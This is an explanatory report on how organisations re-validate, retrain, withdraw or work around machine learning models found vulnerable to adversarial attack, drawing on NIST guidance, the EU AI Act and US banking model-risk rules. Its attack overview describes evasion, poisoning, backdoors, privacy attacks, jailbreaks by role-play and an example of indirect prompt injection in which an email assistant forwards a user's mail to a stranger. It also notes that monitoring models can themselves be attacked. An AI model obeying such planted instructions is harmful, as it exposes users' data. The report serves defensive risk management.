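# Re-validating, retraining or withdrawing machine learning models found vulnerable to adversarial attack

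## Vulnerable models and the possible responses

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Banks use such models to catch fraud, and email services use them to filter spam. People who would gain from a model's mistakes can often cause them on purpose. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how they do this and what might stop them. An adversarial vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone deliberately make a model err, misbehave or reveal information.

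An organisation that learns of such a weakness in its own model can test the model again to see whether it is still fit for use (re-validation), change what it has learned (retraining), or take it out of use (withdrawal). It can also leave the model alone and change something around it. All of these options have drawbacks. Retraining can make a model worse at its ordinary task, withdrawal stops whatever the model was doing, and re-validation may only confirm what people already suspected. Which option makes sense depends first on what a model is and how people attack it.

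### What a trained model is

A model is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values. In supervised learning, the most common form, engineers provide examples with known answers. The training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a score that measures how far the model's outputs are from those answers. For a model *f* with parameters *θ*, training looks for the *θ* that makes the loss *L*(*f*(*x*; *θ*), *y*) small on average over the training examples, where *x* is an input and *y* its correct answer. The engineers then test the model on examples not used in training and, if they are satisfied with the results, deploy it.

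A hypothetical bank uses a classifier to detect fraud, trained on past payments that its investigators had marked as fraudulent or genuine. The classifier scores each payment based on the amount, time, payee and device, and how these compare with the customer's habits. If the score is above a threshold, the bank holds the payment for a member of staff to review; if it is below, the payment goes through. The bank then learns that thieves can bring a fraudulent payment's score under the threshold by making small changes that take almost no money or effort. Nobody has broken into the bank's computers, and the software runs as its programmers intended.

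The bank's classifier is a predictive model, which sorts or scores things. Generative models produce text, images or other content, and the best known are the large language models behind chatbots. A developer first trains a large language model on an enormous body of text, then adjusts it with a smaller, more careful round of training called fine-tuning. Few organisations do the initial training themselves, and most build on a model that somebody else trained, so they can inherit its vulnerabilities.

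### The main families of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used classification of these attacks. Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), groups attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which the attacker strikes, and what the attacker wants, controls and knows. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs, or get private information out of it. With generative models, an attacker may also want to get around the owner's restrictions on use. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the model, while a "black-box" attacker can do little more than send it inputs and look at the outputs.

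Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs and caused an image classifier to misread them. Training adjusts the parameters *θ* to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker holds them fixed and looks for a small change *δ* to the input *x* that makes the loss *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) large. Knowing the parameters helps but is not necessary. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods, which work without that knowledge, typically need fewer than a thousand queries to the model.

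In fields such as finance and computer security, the altered input must still do its job, which further constrains the attacker. A disguised fraudulent payment, for example, still has to deliver the money to the thief. This rules out many of the changes that work on images, but it should give the bank little comfort. In one real case that NIST describes, investigators examined 4,600 images that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, so the bank should probably worry more about patient thieves using simple methods like these than about mathematically sophisticated attacks.

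Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the training data or the training process and so changes what the model learns. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. Some poisoning degrades a model's overall performance, which an operator will usually notice in the ordinary performance figures. Poisoning that affects only a handful of chosen inputs is much harder to spot.

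A backdoor is implanted behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces a well-known example from 2017, in which a model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when a small yellow square is on it. Such a model behaves normally on signs without the square, so it passes ordinary tests.

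Poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. In the real cases in the NIST taxonomy, the victims were systems that kept learning from whatever data came in. Retraining in response to one attack can therefore make another possible. If the bank retrains its classifier every month on recent payments, thieves have a way to put examples into the training set. The NIST taxonomy describes the same problem in detectors that guard industrial plants, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant.

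Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals the person's diagnosis. In model extraction, the attacker sends the model many queries and uses the answers to try to build a copy that performs about as well. Attackers often want the copy for another purpose. For example, a thief with a good enough copy of a bank's fraud classifier could test payments on it without alerting the bank's fraud team. The bank cannot recover the copy by changing its own model, although retraining may make the copy a less reliable guide to that model.

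Prompt injection affects only systems built on language models. These models receive their operator's instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text, so someone can hide instructions in the material. For example, an email assistant summarising a user's inbox may forward the user's mail to a stranger if one of the messages tells it to. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases where users type the overriding instructions themselves. The risk grows when the model can also act, by running code or querying a database. Smith and Ingram mention a vulnerability in Microsoft 365's Copilot, an office assistant, that could have led to data theft through documents supplied to guide the model.

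The remaining kind of attack is the jailbreak, in which the attacker is a user who writes a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character who has no rules. The model's owner is trying to prevent misuse by its own users, and the victim may be a third party who has never heard of the system.

### Why a model flaw differs from a software bug

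Some vulnerabilities found in machine learning models, though not all, are ordinary software bugs, which organisations can fix by correcting the code, testing it and shipping a patch. Retraining the model would not fix them. Smith and Ingram describe more than 100 malicious models found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public repository. The models' makers had exploited a file format that lets a model file run code when someone opens it. The same survey describes a flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, that let an attacker run code of their choice.

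A flaw in what the model has learned cannot be traced to a faulty line of code. The behaviour comes from all the parameters together, and reading them tells an engineer very little. In the slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) prints the weights of a tiny network, a few rows of decimals, and calls weights "meaningless to scan". The same slides advise organisations to scan models they download. The two points are compatible because a scanner can find malicious code packed into a model file but cannot predict from the weights how the model will behave. An organisation that buys a model therefore cannot audit it in the way it might audit open-source software.

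The failure is also statistical. Even at its best, the bank's classifier misses some fraud, so a single missed fraudulent payment does not show that it is vulnerable. It is vulnerable if a thief can cause a miss at will, or at least far more often than would happen by chance. The natural measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim in a stated test. "Fixed" is therefore a weaker claim about a model than about a program, because it means only that the rate fell in a particular test, against the attacks that the testers thought to try.

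Vassilev and colleagues summarise a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompts will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. Testing and repair can still make an attack take more effort than most attackers can manage or will bother with, which may be enough for a bank, and Vassilev and colleagues do not conclude that defence is pointless.

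Changing a model can have side effects that a programmer can often avoid when changing one function in a program. A model uses the same parameters for every input, so an adjustment meant for one kind of payment can shift the scores of others. Adversarial training, which means retraining on attack examples with their correct labels, is one of the more dependable defences against evasion. It usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, which at the bank might mean that more honest customers have their payments held up. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that optimising for robustness can make a model's treatment of different groups less fair.

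Replacing the model may not help either, since attacks often transfer between models. An input crafted to fool one model frequently fools another trained separately for the same task, apparently because the two have learned similar boundaries between classes. If the bank bought a rival product trained on similar payments, the thieves' method might still work. The bank would have to test the replacement against that method before relying on it.

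### What an organisation can do

*Re-validation* is testing a model again, after a finding or a change, to decide whether it is still fit for its use. It gives the organisation information but does not change the model. Sometimes that is enough, as when the tests show that an attack from the research literature does not work on the model. More often, re-validation comes both before and after some other response.

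*Retraining* means changing a model's learned parameters, either by training it further or by starting from scratch. It may involve adversarial training if the threat is evasion, or finding and removing the corrupted examples and starting again if the threat is poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning on clean data, so the choice between a light adjustment and a fresh start can matter a good deal.

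*Withdrawal* means taking a model out of use, temporarily or for good. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot it released on Twitter in 2016, after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours. Tay was easy to withdraw because nobody depended on it. A bank that switches off its fraud classifier still has to check incoming payments, so it needs a *fallback*, such as fixed rules or human review, to do the model's job in the meantime. Withdrawal makes things worse if the fallback catches less fraud than the flawed model did.

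Other responses come before these or alongside them. *Rollback* means returning to an earlier version of the model. It suits cases where a known update introduced the problem, such as one that added a batch of poisoned data. It is less likely to help against evasion, because the earlier version learned from much the same payments and may well have the same weakness.

A *compensating control* is a safeguard that lowers risk without changing the model, such as an input filter, a cap on queries per user, or a limit on the model's permissions. The bank could delay large payments to new payees whatever the classifier's score. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing the system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can access it. They also point out that when a second model monitors the first, a popular control, attackers can target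 the monitoring model too, and both models may fail on the same inputs.

*Restricted use* keeps the model running but limits the decisions it can make. The bank might let the classifier clear small payments on its own and send everything else to staff. Finally, the organisation can *accept the risk* and keep using the model as before. Unlike neglect, this requires a named person to review the finding and record the decision.

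Every other response also involves some acceptance, since each leaves a *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the organisation has carried out the response. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* quotes Vassilev as saying that organisations need a "risk budget" they can live with and a plan for recovering from a breach. It also quotes him as saying, in March 2025, that attacks outnumbered and outmatched the available defences.

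### The life of a finding

A finding is a recorded report that a particular model has a particular vulnerability. Some findings come from an internal red team, a group of staff who attack the organisation's own systems to find weaknesses. Others come from outside researchers, whom some companies pay through bug bounties. Outside researchers have evaded commercial products including Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection.

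Published papers are a third source, but their volume is hard to keep up with. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. Few papers concern the reader's own model, and Smith and Ingram caution that academic attacks may fail under operational conditions. Suppliers may also announce that a model or component they sold has a flaw. Sometimes the first sign of a vulnerability is an incident. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

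After several customers report thefts, a fraud analyst at the invented bank notices that the payments look oddly alike and that all of them scored just under the classifier's threshold. She records this as a finding, noting which version of the classifier was running, what the payments had in common and whether the thefts are still going on.

The model team next tries to reproduce the weakness. It sets up a copy of the classifier away from live payments, takes a sample of past frauds that the classifier caught, and makes the same small changes to them. If many now get past the classifier, the weakness is real, and the team has a first estimate of the attack success rate. If few do, the team should not dismiss the report quickly, because the analyst may have seen a different version of the model, or the thieves may be better at evading it than the testers. Vassilev and colleagues note that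 evaluations can underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck will achieve. The team also has to check whether the cause is evasion or poisoned training data, since poisoning could produce similar symptoms but need a quite different remedy.

The bank next rates how serious the vulnerability is. It considers how easily a thief could repeat the attack, how much money each success would bring, and how many payments depend on the classifier alone. The rating is higher because thieves already use the method. NIST's taxonomy describes risk in these terms, as the extent of a threat together with the severity of the outcome. It sets no acceptable level of risk because that depends too much on the application.

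Then somebody has to decide, preferably somebody who answers for both fraud losses and customer complaints, because most of the options reduce one but increase the other. The taxonomy states that it deliberately leaves aside how organisations should make such decisions, and official instructions elsewhere fill only part of the gap. Suppose the bank delays payments that fit the pattern, as a temporary compensating control, and tells the model team to retrain the classifier.

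After retraining the model, the team has to re-validate it. The team repeats the original attack, then tries an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the new defence, because thieves who find their method blocked will look for a variation. It also runs a large sample of honest payments through both versions to see whether the new version holds up any that the old one let through. If the results are poor, the team takes them back to whoever made the decision.

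If the retest results are good enough, the bank closes the finding. The closing record states what the bank changed, the attack success rate before and after, the residual risk and the name of the person who accepted it. Because a test measures a model at one moment and against the attacks known then, the record also lists what would reopen the case, such as a new version of the classifier or a new series of thefts that score just under the threshold.

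## What security guidance and law tell organisations to do

Security guidance describes how a careful organisation handles weaknesses in its systems, and most organisations can choose whether to follow it. Law imposes duties but covers fewer systems. Banks and makers of medical devices also have regulators with their own rules on models. The general guidance is fairly detailed about what to prepare before a flaw is found and what to check after a repair, but much less detailed about when to retrain a model and when to switch it off.

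### NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of 106 outcomes that a security programme for any computer system should achieve, such as keeping tested backups. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, go through the outcomes one by one and add any considerations specific to AI.

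The tables have a column for each of three concerns. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI for security work, and "Thwart" covers attackers who use AI. Each outcome has a proposed priority in each column of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational), with a warning that foundational does not mean low. Where nothing specific to AI was found, the tables state that standard cybersecurity practices apply, meaning that the organisation's existing security programme is enough.

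The document is a preliminary draft from December 2025 and may change significantly. NIST planned to follow it with a fuller public draft in 2026, and held three online working sessions on it that spring. By mid-November 2026, NIST had renamed the project page *Cyber SI Profile* (SI stands for "super intelligence") but had listed no later draft there. NIST is also revising its taxonomy of attacks. The new draft, released for comment on 9 November (NIST, 2026), concentrates on attacks against agentic AI systems, which carry out tasks as well as produce answers.

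Megas and colleagues drew on published literature, expert advice and public working sessions, and they describe setting priorities as subjective. The Profile is therefore good evidence of what NIST and its advisers expect from a careful organisation. Nobody has compared organisations that follow it with those that do not, so it is unknown whether they suffer fewer successful attacks. The same caution applies to the other guidance and to the law.

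A legal briefing, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, describes the draft as nonbinding but suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat it as a benchmark for reasonable care. If they do, a bank that ignored the framework and then lost customers' money would have to justify that decision.

### Recording the flaw and choosing a response

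Outcome ID.RA-01 in the Profile is that an organisation identifies, validates and records the vulnerabilities in its assets. Megas and colleagues give it high priority in all three columns and name adversarial input as a new class of vulnerability to identify and track. The fraud analyst's finding would then go into the same register as an unpatched server. Otherwise, a security team might decide that the problem belongs to somebody else, since nobody broke into anything.

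Under the guidance, organisations should also have someone read AI journals, where new jailbreaks and prompt injection techniques are more likely to appear than in the usual sources of security news. Another high-priority outcome is that the organisation then records how likely each threat is and how much harm it could do.

There is much less advice on what to do once the flaw is in the register. Outcome ID.RA-06, which covers choosing, planning and tracking a response, has the lowest of the three priorities in the Secure column and a note that standard practice applies. The same is true of the entries on ranking risks and on handling reports from outsiders. Outcome PR.PS-02, on maintaining, replacing and removing software in proportion to risk, also has the standard practice note in that column, along with general advice to patch AI frameworks and libraries. This advice works for ordinary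 software bugs but not for a weakness that the model has learned.

It is also hard to reconcile with the draft's description of the Secure column, which says that AI vulnerabilities tend to be harder than other kinds to identify, diagnose and document. Some are also described as difficult to fix because they are inherent in the model or its training data. If so, choosing a response to them should be harder too.

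The procedure for other flaws seems to apply here too, even though the options differ. The bank should therefore name an owner for the finding, compare the possible responses, record its choice and check that somebody carries it out. But these steps do not tell a manager whether to retrain the classifier.

Some of the governance entries are a little more useful. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to include AI risks in their risk appetite statements, which formally set out how much risk an organisation will accept, and to update those statements regularly. They want a human to be responsible for an AI system's actions. In the Defend column, they suggest agreeing in advance on response options for particular problems, including prompt injection and data poisoning. They note that organisations assess AI risk differently from other software risk because AI systems are less predictable,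 but they do not give a method.

### Changing the model

Under outcome ID.RA-07 of the draft, which concerns managing changes and exceptions, Megas and colleagues warn that even small changes to an AI system may introduce risks that nobody can know about beforehand. The effects can be difficult or impossible to predict without making the change and testing the result.

For the bank, this means that nobody can properly approve a retrained classifier from a plan alone. The model team can explain which attack examples it intends to add and why, but it cannot say how many legitimate payments the new version will delay until that version exists. In a sensible approval process, a manager would therefore first allow the team to build a candidate, then decide whether to deploy it after seeing the test results. The draft does not set out this process, but it is hard to see how else an organisation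 could act on the warning.

The guidance recommends that organisations use version control to record every change to the hardware, software, configuration and training data. It also recommends that they manage hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training begins, as carefully as the software. These records let the bank work out what differs between two versions of its classifier. They also help in an investigation, when organisations should preserve the training settings, the date of training and the version of the dataset, according to the entry on preserving incident data (RS.AN-07).

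For AI used in security work, Megas and colleagues suggest adversarial tests and "evaluation gates", which are checks that a new version must pass before release. If safety or quality drops, the organisation should block deployment. They also caution that accuracy is often an incomplete measure, and that a single summary score can hide an important change.

Their example is the F1 score, which combines two measures. For the bank, precision is the share of held payments that really are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the classifier holds. With precision *P* and recall *R*, the score is

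F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose the original classifier has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6, and adversarial training swaps the two figures. F1 is about 0.69 in both cases, so a report that gave only this score would show no change. But the new version catches 80% of fraud instead of 60%, and 40% of the payments it holds are legitimate, up from 20%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the bank minds losing money to fraud compared with annoying its customers. Megas and colleagues therefore advise organisations to choose measures that match their goals.

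### Having something to go back to

Megas and colleagues tell organisations to prepare for rollback by keeping protected, regularly tested backups of validated model versions, clean training data and configuration files. An incident plan for AI systems should include steps to reduce the model's access to data, tools or networks, find the problem in the logs, and restore a stable version of the model and, if necessary, an earlier version of the dataset.

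Reducing a model's access is a quick compensating control. If an email assistant starts following instructions hidden in messages, the organisation can revoke its permission to send mail within minutes, long before anyone has worked out how to repair the model. Reducing access does less for the bank's classifier, which only decides which payments staff look at. The nearest equivalent is to stop it clearing large payments by itself.

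According to the entry on resilience (PR.IR-03), rolling back a model may not help, because earlier versions may have the same flaw, such as susceptibility to adversarial input. It may then be difficult to create and deploy a model that resists the newly discovered attack. The bank's classifier is probably in this position.

An old version can also be worse for reasons unrelated to the attack. Customers' habits and other thieves' methods change, so last year's classifier may miss kinds of fraud that the current one catches. Megas and colleagues recommend regularly testing backups and previous models for this deterioration. For defensive AI, they also recommend checking backups for poisoning. If a bank retrains every month and discovers in June that thieves began planting examples in March, it cannot safely restore the April version.

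The draft comes closest to explaining how to choose between responses in its entry on carrying out a recovery plan, RC.RP-01. In the simplest cases, an organisation restores data from a backup, updates software or changes login credentials. More complicated cases may require returning to an older version of the system, and the most complicated may require retraining the model completely. The difficulty of recovery depends on the type of attack, the type of model and the severity of the incident.

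The list is useful, but it ranks the responses by difficulty, not by how well they work. An organisation that tried the easiest options first and retrained only when they failed could waste a lot of time. New passwords do not help against evasion, and if the training data is corrupt, rolling back works only if a clean version exists. It is better to establish the cause first and then choose the response that addresses it. The draft supports this reading, since the entry on finding an incident's root cause (RS.AN-03) has high priority in every column. The entry also says that organisations may need new expertise and tools to diagnose attacks such as adversarial input.

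Switching a model off gets less attention than repairing it. Megas and colleagues mention disabling AI components and advise organisations to have backup plans. In the Secure column, they also give high priority to identifying which business outcomes rely on AI systems and telling the teams concerned. The bank needs to know which outcomes rely on its classifier before withdrawing it. If the classifier has been clearing a million payments a day and only five people review payments by hand, they can't realistically review them all, and the bank should find that out before an incident.

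Organisations that buy a model may not be able to retrain it, and they have less insight into how it works than those that build their own. The draft advises them to coordinate with the supplier when responding to an incident. They would be wise to agree beforehand whether the supplier must repair a learned weakness, how quickly, and whether they may keep using the previous version in the meantime.

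For AI used in defence, the draft also calls for the organisation to check the restored model and its training data for leftover poisoning, and to confirm that accuracy and the false-positive rate have returned to expected levels, before declaring operations normal. The Secure column again lists only standard practice. There is no obvious reason why a model that prices insurance should need less checking after a repair than one that detects intruders, so organisations would do well to apply the fuller advice to both.

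### Triggers without values

An organisation could settle much of this in advance by writing down triggers, the conditions under which it will roll back or switch off a model without further debate. Under outcome RS.MA-05 of the draft, which covers the criteria for starting recovery, Megas and colleagues tell organisations to define "triggers for when to roll back an AI component." They add that recovery may include retraining or disabling AI modules.

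That instruction appears only in the Defend column, which is about AI that does security work. For other AI systems, the entry calls for standard practice and assigns the lowest priority. The document's examples of AI-enabled defence include preventing fraud, so the bank's classifier probably qualifies. An insurer's use of AI to set premiums is listed under Secure. If customers learned to game the insurer's model by making small changes to their applications, the insurer would have much the same problem as the bank but no instruction to define a trigger. This difference looks unintended, and the insurer would lose nothing by following the stricter advice.

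Several other entries likewise leave organisations to set the conditions themselves. Organisations should define the conditions for disabling an AI system's autonomy, establish criteria for triaging AI incidents, and use confidence thresholds that show whether an output is reliable enough to act on. None of the entries on risk assessment, incident response or recovery gives a figure.

The draft suggests some things to measure that could help in setting triggers. Its entries on defensive AI mention how often staff override a model, how often monitoring detects drift and whether adversarial inputs show a pattern. To estimate the size of an incident, they suggest looking at the effect on the model's integrity, the amount of sensitive data exposed and how long the model was unavailable. A bank could build a trigger from these measures. For example, it might stop the classifier clearing large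 payments unaided if staff find more than a certain number of disguised frauds in a week, but the draft does not specify that number.

The lack of a set threshold is reasonable, because no single threshold would suit both a spam filter, whose mistakes waste a few seconds of somebody's time, and a fraud classifier, whose mistakes can lose a customer their savings. According to the document, the trade-offs of a given safeguard differ from one setting to another. A worked example could still have shown how an organisation might arrive at its own threshold, and a later draft may include one.

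Even a rough trigger for stopping a model is worth setting before an incident. Once customers are losing money, the people who depend on the model will have reasons to keep it running, even if those who answer for the losses have reasons to stop it. The two groups are more likely to agree on a sensible limit when neither knows whom it will favour in the next incident.

### The controls and framework behind the Profile

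The Profile refers readers to two older NIST documents for much of the detail. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. Megas and colleagues attach safeguards from it to each outcome.

The flaw remediation control in NIST SP 800-53, SI-2, requires an organisation to identify, report and correct flaws in its systems. The organisation must test updates for effectiveness and side effects before installing them, and must install security updates within a period that it sets. Testing for side effects suits retraining well, but the deadline is harder to apply. A supplier's patch already exists when the period begins, whereas a model team may spend months on a more robust classifier and still not succeed. An organisation that sets one deadline for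 all its flaws will probably miss it for models, or meet it with hurried, poorly tested retraining.

CM-4, the control on impact analysis, requires the organisation to work out the security effects of a change before making it. For a model, the organisation can do this by retraining and testing a copy away from live operations and treating the results as its analysis, even though the Profile warns that predicting the effects may be impossible. The bank's model team already has such a copy, which it used to reproduce the thieves' attack.

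NIST has been writing overlays to adapt these controls to AI. An overlay selects the controls that matter most for a particular use and adjusts them to fit. One planned overlay is for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive models, which would include the bank's classifier. Others cover generative AI and agents. The overlays are the natural place for NIST to explain what counts as correcting a flaw in a model's weights.

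NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is also voluntary, but it is broader than the security documents and covers taking a system out of use more fully. It recommends that organisations have mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. If a system poses an unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, the organisation should safely stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk.

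This gives the bank a principle for withdrawal but no threshold, since under the framework each organisation decides how much risk it can tolerate. "Inconsistent with intended use" is also open to interpretation. A classifier that catches ordinary fraud as well as before, but misses fraud by one group of thieves, is arguably doing most of what the bank intended. The bank would have to decide whether the intended use included resisting deliberate evasion, as it surely did for a fraud detector. The framework may also change, since NIST is revising it, according to the Profile.

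### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is legally binding, unlike NIST's framework. The Act's strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, and AI safety components of certain regulated products. It expressly excludes fraud detection from the creditworthiness category. The bank's fraud classifier is therefore probably not high-risk, but its loan-approval model probably is, even if the same team built both with the same methods.

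Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Adversarial vulnerability is therefore a matter of legal compliance as well as good practice. But the word "appropriate" leaves much to judgement. Every model fails against some attack, so a successful attack cannot by itself put a system in breach. The provider (the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts its name to it) has to judge whether the particular weakness makes the system less robust than it ought to be.

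Article 20 applies as soon as the provider has reason to believe that the system does not comply. The provider must then immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the organisations that distribute or use it. A provider with a convincing finding therefore cannot wait for somebody to suffer harm before acting.

The Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than security teams usually do. Withdrawing a system means preventing it from reaching the market through the supply chain. A recall means getting it back from the organisations that already use it, or taking it out of service there. A provider that finds a serious flaw in a widely used system may have to do both.

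The Act also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. This is the clearest instruction to stop in any of these texts, and it applies even to a deployer that did not build the model and cannot repair it. The Act does not supply a fallback, so the deployer should have one ready. Authorities can also order corrective action, withdrawal or recall.

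High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. Retraining may make a new assessment necessary, because the Act requires one after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

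Retraining a credit model to resist a new attack would not usually change its purpose, but it could easily affect compliance, because the assessment covers accuracy, which adversarial training tends to reduce. The provider may not know whether the change is substantial until it has retrained and tested the model. Adding an input filter instead of retraining might also count as a substantial change if the filter rejects many honest applications, because the definition refers to the whole AI system.

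Retraining is not a substantial modification if it follows a plan in the original assessment that describes how the provider will retrain the model, what may change and what limits on performance will continue to apply. The Act explicitly makes the same allowance for systems that continue to learn in use, provided that the technical documentation sets out the changes. Providers that expect attacks therefore have a reason to include defensive retraining in the first assessment. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal obligations, so a deployer should be careful when retraining a system it has bought.

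Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, there will be no enforcement decisions to show how robust a model must be, or how regulators will treat a provider that added a filter instead of retraining the model.

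The table sets out what prompts action under each document, what the organisation should then do and who has to comply.

| Document | Trigger | Response it names | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile (Megas and colleagues) | For AI used in defence, conditions that the organisation defines; for other AI, its usual criteria for starting recovery | Restore from backup, update software or change credentials; roll back; retrain completely; disable AI components | No; it is a preliminary draft |
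| SP 800-53, controls SI-2 and CM-4 | Discovery of a flaw, or a proposed change | Correct the flaw and test the update; analyse the change before making it | US federal agencies only |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use, or unacceptable risk | Replace, disengage or deactivate the system; stop until the risk is manageable | No |
| EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems | Reason to think that the system does not comply | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
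| EU AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems | Reason to think that use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Inform the provider or distributor and the authorities; suspend use | Yes, from the same dates |
| EU AI Act, changes to high-risk systems | A substantial modification | Carry out a new conformity assessment | Yes, from the same dates |

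## How model-risk rules in banking and medicine handle a security finding

Banks had rules for checking their models long before most of them worried about anyone attacking one. Makers of medical devices need a regulator's permission to sell many of their products, and sometimes to change them. Both sets of rules mainly address accidental model errors, so they don't fit well with findings about attackers causing errors on purpose. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, warned NIST in a 2022 letter that AI-based attacks often "fall through the cracks between current cybersecurity and risk frameworks," according to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*.

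### The US banking guidance, old and new

Model risk management is an organisation's rules for approving, checking, monitoring and retiring models. The best-known version is SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two regulators asked each bank to have people independent of the developers validate its models, and to keep an inventory of its models that includes recently retired ones.

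Validators were to check whether a model's design made sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it in use. Banks were to review every model at least once a year. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or allow it only under very tight constraints until the problems were fixed.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the older guidance applied to all banks. The regulators expect the new one to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance drops the annual review, and each bank now decides how often to validate a model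 based on the model's purpose, its method and how much it changes.

The regulators also say that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or unsafe banking.

Suppose the invented bank is American and large enough for the guidance to be relevant. Its fraud classifier is within scope because it is a statistical model that does not generate content. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions based on a model's output, which surely includes losses to thieves who have learned to fool the classifier. The bank should also rate the classifier as highly material, because so many payments depend on it, and therefore check it more rigorously than a model that forecasts demand for office supplies.

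But the checks in the guidance could easily miss the attack. Outcomes analysis, the comparison of outputs with real events, usually relies on averages. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 fraudulent payments a day and the classifier holds 600, a recall of 60%. A new gang then adds 20 disguised payments a day and the classifier misses them all, an attack success rate of 100%. Overall recall falls only to 600/1,020, or about 58.8%. Chance alone often moves the daily figure by more than that, and a bank that investigates only when recall drops below 55% would not investigate.

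When a model stops performing as expected, the Federal Reserve suggests adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it, or adding an overlay. Recalibration usually corrects the scale of a model's scores without changing much of what it has learned, so it would not help if disguised fraud and honest payments get the same score. Redevelopment would include retraining. An overlay is a correction that people apply to a model's output, such as holding all large payments to new payees, and works as a compensating control.

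The regulators never mention deliberate attack or taking a model out of use. Their description of a model inventory covers models in development or in use, but no longer includes recently retired ones. A bank planning a rollback would be wise to keep listing them, since it needs to know which earlier versions it still has and why it stopped using them.

In their guidance, regulators ask banks to assess the combined risk of their models as well as the risk of each one, because several may rely on the same data or methods. Attacks often transfer between similar models, so a bank that finds a vulnerability in its fraud classifier should test its other payment models too.

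The regulators also accept that an urgent business need may force a bank to use a model before validation is finished. The bank should then tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This guidance concerns new models, but the same reasoning applies to a model the bank has retrained in a hurry.

### Generative models and agents

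The April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. Rob Nichols, who heads the American Bankers Association, welcomed the exclusion as a help to responsible innovation, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026). The consultancy Protiviti (2026) argued that the risks of these systems go beyond traditional model risk and that neither the 2011 nor the 2026 guidance deals with them adequately. The regulators promised in the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

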